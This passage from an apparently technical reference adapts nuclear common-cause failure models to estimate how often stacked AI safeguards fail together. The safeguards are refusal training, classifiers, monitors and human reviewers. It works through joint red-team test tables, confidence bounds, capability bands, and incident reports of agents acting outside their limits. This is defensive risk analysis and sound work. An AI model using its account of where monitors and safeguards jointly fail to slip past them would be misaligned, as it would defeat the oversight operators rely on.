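5. They report the capability of the guarded model on each attempt, including its tools and time limit, and measure it on separate tasks. Measuring capability by how often the model beats the safeguards would make the analysis circular.

A weakness of the third step is that a version without refusal training may work differently from the released model, and its actions may be easier or harder for the monitor to spot. The testers can check this by comparing how often the monitor missed each version's actions on attempts that the released model did not refuse, since both versions acted on those.

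The results should go in a table that lists all eight outcomes at each capability level. Suppose testers make 1,000 attempts with each of two models and get these counts.

| Safeguards that fail | Less capable model | More capable model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 962 | 640 |
| Refusal training only | 12 | 90 |
| Classifier only | 14 | 110 |
| Monitor only | 8 | 60 |
| Refusal training and classifier | 2 | 40 |
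| Refusal training and monitor | 0 | 15 |
| Classifier and monitor | 1 | 20 |
| All three | 1 | 25 |

The three safeguards fail against the more capable model on 17%, 19.5% and 12% of attempts. If they failed independently, all three would fail together on 0.4% of attempts, but the observed figure is 2.5%, about six times as high. Capability is the same throughout the column, so it cannot explain this excess, and the testers should look for another shared cause, such as a type of attack that all three handle badly. The other column has one triple failure, also well above the roughly 0.003 expected under independence, but a single event gives little information about the size of the excess.

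The analyst can use such a table to estimate Q_1, Q_2 and Q_3 directly from counts and demands. Kelly and Hemphill tested this approach against several others on simulated failures with known probabilities. It performed best when every kind of failure had appeared at least once. The beta-factor method was cautious and sometimes overestimated the true probability by several orders of magnitude.

### What 300 clean attempts show

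Joint failures may not appear at all. If the probability that all three safeguards fail is p, the probability of seeing no joint failure in n independent attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance. For 300 attempts,

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, which gives p = 0.00994, or about 0.01.

If no events occur in 300 trials, the direct estimate of the event probability p is zero, which nobody should use. Kelly and Hemphill suggest adding half an event to the count, which gives 0.5/300, or about 0.0017. The 95% upper confidence bound on p is approximately 3/n, where n is the number of trials, which gives 0.01 here.

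The bound needs no assumption about dependence between the safeguards, because the testers treat the whole stack as one system. In *Assessing the Reliability of Diverse Fault-Tolerant Systems*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini consider it unrealistic to assume that diverse software channels fail independently. They note that standard statistics can estimate the whole system's reliability from realistic testing, but that these methods do not use its fault-tolerant structure.

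For good safeguards, however, a bound of 0.01 is weak. If each fails on 1% of attempts, the separate pass rates already imply that all three fail together on at most 1%, so the clean test adds little. It also gives almost no information about β. The chance of a clean record is 86% with β = 0.05, 22% with β = 0.5, and still 5% if the safeguards always fail together. Showing that the joint probability is below 0.0005 would take about 6,000 clean attempts, and showing that it is below the one in a million predicted by independence would take three million. Other software presents the same problem. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, Part 7 of IEC 61508 recognises that very high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate by such testing.

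The 300 attempts must also be independent. If the testers had ten ideas for attacks and tried thirty wordings of each, and all the wordings of one idea succeed or fail together, they have made only ten independent attempts, and the bound rises from 0.01 to 0.26. Real tests usually fall between these two cases, and the analyst may not know where. In *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, Salako and Zhao (2022) build the analyst's doubts about independence into the calculation and derive conservative bounds for a system that has shown no failures.

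### What changes when the test is over

The bound of 0.01 applies only to the guarded model, safeguards and mix of demands that were tested. Suppose the testers made all 300 attempts on the less capable of the company's two versions from the earlier example, where the safeguards fail together one time in a million. They would almost certainly see no joint failures. But if 10% of real attempts use the more capable version, where the safeguards fail together 12.5% of the time, the overall probability of joint failure is about 0.0125, which is above the bound. The testers would need 300 attempts without a joint failure on each version to claim a bound of about 0.01 for both.

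How testers choose the attacks causes similar errors within a single version. Suppose all three safeguards fail together on 0.1% of common attacks and on 5% of a rarer type. A test with equal numbers of each gives a joint failure rate of 2.6%. If the rarer type makes up 5% of real attempts, the true rate is 0.35%, and a tester who has labelled the attacks by type can correct for the difference by reweighting the results. If attackers learn which type works, the true rate moves towards 5% and the correction soon becomes outdated, even though the model and safeguards have not changed. Reweighting also cannot correct for a type of attack that the test left out.

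Complete records are particularly useful when the company changes one safeguard. If it retrains the classifier, the testers can run the stored attempts through the new version and keep the outcomes for refusal training and the monitor. They can avoid repeating the whole test this way as long as the attackers would not have adapted to the new classifier and the developers did not train it on those attempts. If the company changes the guarded model, the testers have to rerun every safeguard, because the new model produces different answers and actions.

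Even at one point in time, a safeguard that helps with one model may do little for another. *Enmo Safety* (2026) tested an external safeguard on six language models. The share of unsafe outcomes fell from 12.9% to 7.1% on one model and from 10.2% to 3.6% on a second, but did not change statistically significantly on the other four. The evidence is thin. Each result comes from a single run, and real effects on the other four models may have been too small to reach significance. The two positive results (p-values of 0.035 and 0.036) would also not remain significant after a standard correction for six comparisons. Still, a developer has little reason to assume that a result from one model will hold for the next.

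Software engineers have looked for ways to use an old system's record without making that assumption. *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) uses an older system's failure history to assess conservatively a replacement that people believe to be better. *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety* (Salako, Strigini and Zhao) similarly combines statistical evidence with a claim of improvement, and the crucial input is the analyst's confidence in that claim.

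A simple calculation shows how much rests on it. Suppose earlier tests had established that the safeguards fail together on at most 1% of attempts against the old model. The analysts are 90% confident that they do no worse against the new one, and can say nothing about how badly they might do otherwise. The probability of a joint failure on the next attempt is then at most

0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.109.

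More than nine-tenths of this comes from the 10% doubt, so extra tests on the old model would be nearly useless. For an ordinary software upgrade, engineers can often support the claim that the new version does at least as well as the old one by pointing to the faults they have fixed. When the change is a more capable guarded model, it is in dispute whether the safeguards do at least as well.

### Incidents without a count of demands

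In 2026, AI developers and outside investigators published reports on incidents in which AI agents acted outside the limits set for them. These reports are the closest thing AI has to the nuclear industry's failure reports, but they rarely give the number of harmful attempts or risky tasks on which the safeguards worked. Without that number, no one can calculate a probability of failure per demand from the incidents.

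Kelly and Hemphill explain that engineers devised the Greek-letter estimates, which are ratios, to avoid having to know the number of demands. The alpha factors have the same advantage, but both methods still need a fair count of single failures. Nuclear plants report ordinary component failures as well as shared ones, whereas AI incidents come to public attention mainly when something has gone badly wrong, which usually means that several safeguards have failed.

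The 291 events in the earlier joint test included three triple failures, three pair failures and 285 single failures. If the public heard of all three triple failures, one pair failure and three single failures, those seven reports would give an α_3 of 3/7, or 0.43, about forty times too high. A company that relied on its own logs could instead underestimate α_3, because a blocked attempt leaves a log entry while an attempt that every safeguard misses may go unnoticed.

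Analysts would also have to agree on what counts as one event. If hundreds of agents use the same method within a few days, counting each use as a separate joint failure overstates the evidence, because the failures all have the same cause.

The reports still have other uses. One well-documented joint failure proves that the probability is not zero, and an account of how it happened can reveal a coupling factor that nobody had considered. Testers can add the method behind the failure to their next joint test, where they will know the number of attempts. If a company can say that there were at most a million demands, one joint failure also gives a rough minimum of one in a million for the observed rate.

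### Bounds that need no dependence model

When data on shared failures are very thin, nuclear analysts sometimes leave those failures out of their models. In 1998, the packing that seals the pump shafts failed on both motor-driven and turbine-driven pumps at the Sequoyah plant in Tennessee. The NRC accepts that different kinds of pump can share such a weakness, but advises against adding an explicit event for it to the model, because the data are so limited that the added uncertainty would probably outweigh the benefit. It asks analysts to treat the possible underestimate as an uncertainty.

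An analyst in this position can still limit the answer. If m safeguards have failure probabilities q_1, ..., q_m, then

max(0, Σq_i − (m − 1)) ≤ P(all fail) ≤ min(q_1, ..., q_m).

The upper bound holds because the safeguards cannot all fail together more often than the strongest one fails. For the lower bound, the chance that at least one safeguard works is at most the sum of the chances that each works, which is m − Σq_i. Subtracting this sum from 1 gives a lower bound on the chance that all fail, and we take the maximum with 0 because a probability cannot be negative.

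If the classifier, monitor and human reviewer have failure probabilities of 0.3, 0.1 and 0.02, the probability that all three fail together is between 0 and 0.02. It equals 0.02 in the ordered-threshold case, where any attempt that defeats the reviewer also defeats the other two. A company that knows nothing about the dependence between its safeguards can therefore claim credit only for the strongest one.

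The lower bound becomes useful when safeguards are weak. Three safeguards that each fail on 90% of attempts must fail together on at least 70%, however different their weaknesses are. If each fails on less than two-thirds of attempts, the lower bound is zero.

*Dependence in probabilistic modeling, Dempster-Shafer theory, and probability bounds analysis* (Ferson, Nelsen and colleagues, 2004) reviews methods for calculating bounds when information about dependence is incomplete, including cases where the inputs are also uncertain. Here, if the reviewer's failure probability is between 0.01 and 0.05 and those of the other two safeguards are certainly higher, the upper bound on the probability that all three fail together is 0.05.

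Partial information narrows the range further. If a joint test of only the classifier and the monitor shows that both fail on 1% of attempts, all three safeguards fail together on at most 1%, which is a tighter bound than the 2% given by the reviewer's failure rate alone. Separate results for each capability level can also lower the upper bound. Suppose the monitor fails on 1% of attempts with a weaker model and 40% with a stronger one, while the reviewer fails on 5% and 10%, and attackers use the two models equally often. The overall failure rates are 20.5% for the monitor and 7.5% for the reviewer, so both fail together on at most 7.5% of attempts. Using the lower failure rate at each capability level reduces that upper bound to 0.5 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 5.5%.

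The upper bound also limits the damage if an uncertain claim of improvement is wrong. If separate tests show that the strongest safeguard fails on at most 20% of attempts against the new model, the earlier figure of 0.109 falls to 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.029. Separate tests that take little effort can therefore rule out the worst outcomes, although they can't establish β.

### Screening values

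Nuclear analysts often begin with a rough calculation to choose which groups of components to study in detail. NUREG/CR-5485 provides a screening factor, g, for this step and estimates the probability that shared causes fail the system as g × Q_t, where Q_t is the total failure probability of a single component.

| Group and requirement | g, staggered testing | g, simultaneous testing |
|---|---|---|
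| Two components, one must work | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Three components, one must work | 0.03 | 0.08 |
| Three components, two must work | 0.07 | 0.14 |

A screening value has to be at least as high as the true value, or the analyst may discard a group that matters. For plant equipment, 0.08 is well above the value of about 0.014 implied by the mean alphas of the 2021 generic prior. Nothing shows that 0.08 would be high enough for a stack of AI safeguards under attack. Ghanem and Al-Bander's figure for AI reviewers was 0.46, although it overstates how often a large group fails together. Without further evidence, the only safe screening value is 1, measured against the strongest safeguard, which is the same as the upper bound.

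### Which uncertainty matters more

The next table varies β and Q_t together. Each row represents one capability level, so β covers only shared causes other than capability. The figures assume that there are three identical safeguards and that any shared event defeats all of them. They come from the exact formula that Tunctürk and colleagues applied to three language models, with βQ_t as the probability of a shared event.

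| Failure probability of each safeguard, Q_t | β = 0 | β = 0.05 | β = 0.2 | β = 0.5 | β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 (low capability) | 0.000001 | 0.0005 | 0.002 | 0.005 | 0.01 |
| 0.05 | 0.000125 | 0.0026 | 0.010 | 0.025 | 0.05 |
| 0.2 | 0.008 | 0.017 | 0.044 | 0.101 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 (high capability) | 0.125 | 0.138 | 0.179 | 0.278 | 0.5 |

Moving β from 0 to 1 changes the answer by a factor of 10,000 in the top row and by a factor of four in the bottom row. If a company is sure that its safeguards are strong, dependence between them is by far the larger uncertainty, but it matters much less once the safeguards fail on half of all attempts.

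Most of the variation in the top row comes from the first column. Between β = 0.05 and β = 1, the probability changes only 20-fold. Moving from the top row to the bottom changes it between 50-fold and 275-fold, depending on the column. An analyst who accepts that β is at least 0.05 should therefore worry more about capability than about β if capability could plausibly move Q_t across the whole range from 0.01 to 0.5. If it could only move Q_t from 0.01 to 0.05, the two uncertainties are more evenly matched, because that step raises the probability about fivefold, compared with 20-fold for β.

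Joint tests also need far fewer attempts in the lower rows. Against safeguards that each fail half the time, 300 attempts should produce about 38 joint failures if β is 0 and 83 if it is 0.5, a difference that is easy to detect. With strong safeguards, the same test would probably produce no joint failures if β is 0 and one or two if it is 0.5. Developers can therefore measure dependence most easily with a guarded model that often defeats their safeguards, but they would then have to argue that the result also holds for the weaker models against which the safeguards seldom fail.

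## Models whose parameters depend on capability

Nuclear analysts model fires and earthquakes separately, and use the beta-factor, multiple Greek letter and alpha-factor models only for the remaining shared causes. They give a fire in a cable room its own event in the plant model and trace which pumps and valves it would disable. For earthquakes, they estimate how often the ground shakes at each strength and how likely each component is to fail at that strength, then add up the results.

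The earthquake calculation has the same form as averaging q(θ)³ over capability levels, with shaking strength in place of θ. The main difference is that a plant may go decades without an earthquake, while every harmful attempt involves some level of capability.

Analysts sometimes treat failures as random when they should model them as consequences of a specific stress. In an industry critique, *Review of the Causal Alpha Factor Method*, Wishart, Kiper and Beckton (2026) object to the treatment of extreme environmental stress in nuclear data, such as debris choking a plant's cooling-water intake. This kind of stress caused 21 common-cause events between 2006 and 2020, and α_2 for a pair of components came to 0.219, about ten times the generic 0.0205. Plant models nevertheless treat these failures as random events that could follow any kind of accident. That presumably makes the estimate too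 high in calm conditions and too low when debris is coming in. Wishart and colleagues would model the failures as consequences of the stress, as analysts already do for fires and floods.

*Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model, Component-Specific Priors* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) draws a similar distinction for digital control systems. An "internal" common-cause failure stops redundant channels of one control system, for example because they run the same software. An "external" one is a single control failure that disables several pieces of equipment, perhaps in different plant systems. Only internal failures fit the usual definition of a common-cause failure. Analysts should represent external ones as dependences in the plant's logic model.

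A server that hosts both the classifier and the monitor would be an external cause in this sense. Capability is slightly different, because an AI model can get better at writing exploits without anything breaking. It is more like the ground shaking in an earthquake, a condition that analysts can grade and that changes the failure probability of everything exposed to it. Four kinds of failure model could account for capability.

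### Separate parameters for each band of capability

The simplest extension divides capability into bands and gives each band *b* its own Q_t and alphas. If s_b is the share of harmful attempts in the band and P_b is the probability that all three safeguards fail there, then

P(all three fail) = Σ s_b × P_b.

The previous section's joint test of two models, with 1,000 attempts on each, supplies the numbers for two bands. Every joint failure counts as one event, so the alphas include failures that coincided by chance.

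| Parameter | Less capable model | More capable model |
|---|---|---|
| Q_t, averaged over the safeguards | 0.014 | 0.162 |
| α_2 | 0.079 | 0.208 |
| α_3 | 0.026 | 0.069 |
| All three fail | 0.001 | 0.025 |
| 95% interval for all three failing | 0.00003–0.006 | 0.016–0.037 |

Neither Q_t nor the alphas stayed constant, so a company that reused the old ratios for the more capable model would have been wrong. But the interval for the less capable model spans a factor of about 200, because it is based on a single triple failure. Each new capability band needs its own joint test, and the bands where the safeguards work best need the most attempts.

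Using one average q per band also ignores variation within the band. If q is spread evenly from 0.3 to 0.7, the probability that all three safeguards fail together is 0.145, but using the average of 0.5 gives 0.125. Narrower bands reduce this error but leave fewer attempts in each.

The table gives no value of Q_t for a third, still more capable model. An analyst could estimate one by drawing a curve through the two measured values and extending it by another step of the same size. A straight line and a logistic curve, the S-shaped curve that statisticians often use for probabilities, both fit the two points perfectly, but the line gives 0.31 for the next model and the logistic curve gives 0.72.

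### Weighting the alphas by cause

The causal alpha-factor model splits the alphas by cause of failure instead of by capability. For each cause *i*, the analyst calculates

α_k,i = n_k,i / n_t,i,

where n_k,i is the number of events in which cause *i* failed exactly *k* components and n_t,i is the number of all failure events with that cause. Each cause also has a weight, w_i = n_t,i / n_t, its share of all n_t failure events. The weighted average gives back the ordinary alpha factor:

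α_k = Σ w_i × α_k,i.

This is the special case of the partial alpha factor model in which each cause can spread through only one coupling factor. Nuclear analysts developed it to assess incidents. If inspectors know why a pump failed, the analyst can set that cause's weight to 1 and the others to 0, as Ma and colleagues proposed in the 2021 feasibility study. The result is the probability that the neighbouring pumps would have failed too, given that cause.

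The NRC's data show that the cause of a failure matters a good deal. Ma and colleagues (2026) compare the mean alpha factors for common-cause failures, before any component-specific data is included, with the generic ones.

| Cause | Compared with the generic alphas |
|---|---|
| Component (wear and internal faults) | About 50% lower |
| Design, manufacture and installation | About 40–80% higher |
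| Environment | About two to three times as high |
| Human error | Up to about 25% lower |
| Other or unknown | About 80% lower |

For failures to start in a pair of motor-driven pumps, α_2 is 0.0107 overall but 0.0152 for design causes, 0.0194 for human causes and 0.0347 for environmental causes. The values for these three of the five causes can all exceed the overall value because it is an average weighted by how often each cause occurs.

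This approach is attractive for AI safeguards because capability might change only the weights, which are the shares of failure events due to each cause. Suppose all three safeguards fail in 1% of the events caused by ordinary gaps in the training data, and in 20% of the events caused by the guarded model's work being too subtle for them. If subtle work causes 5% of failure events and training-data gaps cause the rest, α_3 is 0.0195. If a more capable model raises the share caused by subtle work to 50%, α_3 becomes 0.105, and the analyst has to re-estimate only that share.

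However, the alphas for a given cause may change as that cause becomes more severe. Suppose capability is the only cause and three safeguards fail independently at any given capability level. If every simultaneous failure counts toward the alphas, α_3 is 0.14 when each safeguard fails half the time, and rises to 0.52 when capability has increased enough that each fails 80% of the time.

Assigning a single cause to a failure is hard, even for pumps. Wishart and colleagues cite an example from the NRC's coding guide in which humidity made a pump fail after maintenance staff sealed its control cabinet badly and a steam pipe leaked. The database allows only one cause per failure, usually the most immediate one, and two records of the same failure sometimes list different causes. The same problem could arise when an AI safeguard misses an attack. Investigators might blame the attack's wording,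 a gap in the training data or the guarded model's skill, and all three could have contributed.

Investigators may also look harder at the failures that interest them. The nuclear records contain 2 common-cause events of unknown cause against 437.6 independent failures of unknown cause, so unknown causes appear to rarely produce common-cause failures. Wishart and colleagues attribute this to how the events were coded, not to a real difference. Testers who examined only the joint failures of their safeguards would create the same false impression.

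The model also divides scarce data into smaller groups. The error factor, commonly defined as the ratio of the 95th percentile to the median, is above 20 in about a quarter of the entries in the causal dataset and above 10,000 in 5%. Wishart and colleagues would drop every entry above 20 and treat its parameter as undetermined.

### Shocks that fail some of the components

In the binomial failure rate model, each component can fail for reasons of its own, with probability r. A shock hits the whole group with probability μ and fails each component with probability p, independently of the others. The probability that all m components fail is then

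μ(r + p − rp)^m + (1 − μ)r^m.

A common variant adds lethal shocks, which always fail everything. The beta-factor model is the special case with only lethal shocks.

This formula exactly fits the example of the company with two versions of its model. If the shock is the arrival of the more capable version, r = 0.01, μ = 0.1 and p = 0.495 reproduce the failure rates of 0.01 and 0.5. The formula gives 0.0125 for three safeguards and 0.00625 for four, as before. Unlike β and the alphas, r, μ and p don't depend on the number of safeguards, so the company could estimate them with three safeguards and predict the effect of adding a fourth of the same kind.

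Picoco and Rychkov (2024), in *Modeling Common Cause Failure in Dynamic PRA*, converted the alpha factors for four emergency diesel generators into a model with both ordinary and lethal shocks. Ordinary shocks occurred about once every 11,500 hours and caused each generator to fail with probability 0.49. Lethal shocks occurred about once every 490,000 hours. The model has four unknowns, and a group of four generators supplies the four equations needed to solve for them. Three safeguards supply only three equations, too few to determine a model with lethal shocks. Without lethal shocks, the three unknowns r, μ and p use all three equations, leaving none to check the fit.

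A shock that causes no component to fail usually leaves no record. If each of three safeguards has a probability p = 0.1 of failing in a shock, about 73% of shocks would go unseen, and the analyst would have to infer their number from the shocks that did cause failures. AI testers can count shocks directly, whether or not anything fails, if the shock is something they can label, such as a model version or a type of attack.

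The model's weakness is that it treats shocks too rigidly. Every ordinary shock has the same p, so the model covers two levels of capability but not a gradual rise, unless the analyst makes p a function of θ and estimates it at several levels. The standard version also treats each shock as momentary, while a newly released AI model stays in use. Picoco and Rychkov relaxed this second assumption by letting each generator fail at its own time after a shock, during a 24-hour mission. That is closer to what might follow a release, when attackers may need days or weeks to find each safeguard's weak point. But their version covers failures while running, and they leave failures on demand for later research.

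### One load, several strengths

The common load model dates from the 1970s. Each component has a strength, all the components face the same load on a given demand, and a component fails if the load exceeds its strength. Mankamo (2017), in *Extended Common Load Model*, a report for the Swedish nuclear regulator, gives the probability that *m* particular components fail as

P(m fail) = ∫ f(x) F(x)^m dx,

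where f is the probability density of the load and F(x) is the probability that a component's strength is below x. If the load is capability, F is the function q(θ), and the integral is the average of q(θ)^m over capability levels. Of the four models, this one comes closest to the problem as this reference has posed it, since q(θ) appears in it directly.

The original version uses bell curves for load and strength and needs only two parameters, the total failure probability and a correlation. It is mathematically the same as the one-factor model that was inadequate for Chen's 67 language models. Mankamo reports a similar problem with large groups of valves, where the two-parameter version did not match the observed pattern of multiple failures. The extended version therefore adds a second bell curve for extreme loads, with two more parameters.

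| Parameter | Typical value in nuclear use |
|---|---|
| Total failure probability | 0.0001–0.01 |
| Part of it due to extreme loads | 1–5% of the total |
| Correlation under ordinary loads | 0.1–0.5 |
| Correlation under extreme loads | 0.6–0.9 |

Mankamo applies the model to ten pilot valves at the Olkiluoto plant in Finland. Each valve fails with probability 0.04. Three particular valves fail together with probability 0.0036, about 55 times what it would be if they failed independently, and all ten fail together with probability 0.0011. Extreme loads account for less than a tenth of the failures of a single valve but 96% of the cases where all ten fail.

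Those figures come from 34 tests and demands. After the analysts weighted the doubtful events, the record contained five single failures, one double failure, a few fractions of larger failures, and one-twentieth of an event in which all ten valves failed. Mankamo describes sparse data as the main limitation, which the model shares with competing models. Most of the model's parameters also have no simple formula, so analysts need a computer search to find them.

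#### What happens when the load rises

An analyst could apply the model to AI safeguards by defining the load as capability plus the difficulty of each attempt. At a known capability level, only the difficulty varies, and the correlation describes the dependence this variation causes. A more capable AI shifts the whole load curve upwards, but the correlation stays the same if the spread of difficulty does.

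In the two-parameter version with a correlation of 0.4, three safeguards that each fail with probability 0.01 all fail together with probability 0.00017, or about 2% of one safeguard's failures. If capability rises until each fails half the time, all three fail together with probability 0.22, or 45% of one safeguard's failures, compared with 25% if the failures were independent. The share of joint failures rises even though the correlation stays the same. A fixed β cannot reproduce this rise. With β = 0.017, the beta-factor model gives the same 0.00017 at the lower capability level but only 0.13 at the higher one.

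It takes evidence to settle which model is right, and a joint test at the lower level could not provide it, because the two models agree there. The bell curve is an assumption about attempts that nobody has seen yet. The extended version also keeps the total failure probability below 0.5, because of how it fixes the curves relative to one another. This limit hardly matters for valves but could matter for safeguards under skilled attack.

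The common load model can also handle different kinds of safeguards if the analyst gives each its own strength curve and replaces F(x)^m with the product of these curves. A classifier with low strength and a human reviewer with high strength would then reproduce the ordered thresholds of the earlier example. Mankamo describes such an extension for groups that mix old and new designs, but reports that these extensions still rely heavily on engineering judgement.

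### Models that agree on every pair

If safeguards are tested only two at a time, the probability that larger groups fail together must be estimated with a model. Lagos and Ávila (2026), in *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure*, show how much the choice of model matters. They set six models of simultaneous failure to the same pairwise β, the fraction of one component's failure rate that comes from events that also cause a given second component to fail. All six models therefore gave the same results for any pair. They then calculated how many of 30 components would fail, on average, when the first failure occurred.

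| Pairwise β | Shocks that fail every component | Shocks that fail each component with a set probability |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.05 | 1.91 |
| 20% | 1.24 | 6.0 |
| 50% | 1.94 | 15.0 |

The other four models lie between these. For a stack in which any one safeguard can stop the harm, the binomial failure rate model in the right-hand column is less dangerous, although it looks more dangerous when judged by the average. With a pairwise β of 5% and no failures except from shocks, all three safeguards fail together in β² = 0.25% of one safeguard's failures under the binomial model. If every shared event defeats all three, the figure is 5%, twenty times as high. Tests of pairs could not distinguish the two cases.

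Lagos and Ávila also use a broader family of models that includes both columns as special cases. In these models, a shared stress builds up over time, sometimes in jumps, and each component fails once the stress exceeds its own tolerance. A large jump can make several components fail at once. The shared stress reasonably represents capability over a series of releases, at least if the developer never improves the safeguards. If the developer retrains them between releases, the tolerances change too, and that change would have to be modeled separately.

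### Counting capability twice

A failure model that includes capability explicitly still needs a common-cause parameter for everything else the safeguards share. That parameter may already include the effect of capability, in which case the failure model would count the effect twice.

For the same two versions, all three safeguards fail on 0.0125 of attempts if capability is their only shared cause. If other shared causes account for 5% of each safeguard's failures on each version, the analyst applies the beta-factor formula to each version separately, with β = 0.05, and takes the weighted average, which is about 0.0137.

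Another analyst has only the pooled results. All three safeguards failed together on 0.0125 of attempts and each failed on 0.059, so 0.0125/0.059 = 0.21 of one safeguard's failures were failures of the whole group. If the analyst uses this 0.21 as β within each version, the calculation counts the effect of capability twice, once in the separate failure probabilities and once in β.

| Calculation | Less capable version | More capable version | All attempts |
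|---|---|---|---|
| No shared cause except capability | 0.000001 | 0.125 | 0.0125 |
| Residual β of 0.05 | 0.0005 | 0.132 | 0.0137 |
| Pooled fraction of 0.21 as β | 0.0021 | 0.167 | 0.0186 |

(These figures use the standard formula. The exact one, which allows for the high failure rate on the more capable version, gives 0.0142 and 0.0201 in the last two rows.)

If capability is the only shared cause, the overall estimate is 49% too high, but the estimate for the less capable version is off by a factor of about 2,100. The company might withdraw a safe version or add a fourth safeguard where it would help least.

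An analyst who still has the original counts can easily catch this mistake by comparing them with the model's predictions. The double-counted model predicts about 186 triple failures in 10,000 attempts, but the original data had 125. A model that cannot reproduce the data used to estimate it should be rechecked before anyone uses it for prediction.

Estimating the residual β takes more care. On the 1,000 attempts with the more capable version, a β of 0.05 would raise the expected number of triple failures only from 125 to between 132 and 138, well within chance variation. On the 9,000 attempts with the less capable version, it would raise the expected number from 0.009 to about 4.5. A large β is quick to detect when safeguards are weak, but a small β is easier to detect in a long test of strong safeguards, because independent failures then rarely coincide.

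### When a simple model is good enough

The main argument for the simple models is that they require few estimates. The next table shows how many numbers an analyst would have to estimate for three safeguards at five capability levels, not counting the share of attempts at each level.

| Model | Numbers to estimate | What stays fixed across the levels |
|---|---|---|
| Beta factor | 6 | β |
| Alpha factor | 7 | α_2 and α_3 |
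| Common load, two-parameter version | 6 | The correlation |
| Causal alpha factor, two causes | 14 | The alphas for each cause |
| Separate alphas in each band | 15 | Nothing |
| Binomial failure rate, no lethal shocks | 15 | Nothing |

Fifteen numbers are better than six if they are well measured, but may not be if they are guesses. Nuclear analysts have decades of records, yet they still prefer to leave causal alphas out of their standard plant models. Ma and colleagues (2026) judge causal alphas to be more uncertain than component-specific ones.

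Reviewers are also more likely to know the beta-factor model, and those who do can see at once which assumption most affects the result and try another value. With a common load model, that assumption may be the shape of a curve far beyond the data, and few reviewers outside the Nordic nuclear industry will have come across one of these models.

Neither argument justifies leaving capability out, because a fixed β goes out of date whenever the mix of versions changes. The company usually knows which version handled each attempt, so it can apply the ordinary beta-factor or alpha-factor formulas to each version separately, without agreeing on a scale for θ or drawing a curve. This requires a joint test for each version, but reviewers already understand the method.

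A single set of parameters is defensible when only one model version is in use, the safeguards are frozen, and the company repeats the joint test after any change. It is also defensible in the screening calculation described earlier, which sets the shared fraction to 1. When every safeguard fails on half of all attempts, dependence matters much less, so the effort should go into improving the safeguards.

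Separate parameters are better when several versions run side by side, or when the company wants to claim that one version is safer than another. Conditions may still vary within a version, for example if some users have tools or time limits that others lack, and the company would then have to divide that version further.

A continuous curve for q(θ) needs stronger support. It is reasonable between measured capability levels, especially if the analyst fits it to some of them and checks it against the others. Beyond the most capable model tested, the choice between a straight line and a logistic curve can more than double the estimated failure rate of a single safeguard, and it affects the estimate for joint failures even more. Three conditionally independent safeguards would all fail on about 3% of attempts if each had a failure probability of 0.31, but on about 37% if each had a failure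 probability of 0.72. For a model more capable than those already tested, a company has no good substitute for testing at least its strongest safeguard before release and claiming no more protection than that safeguard provides.
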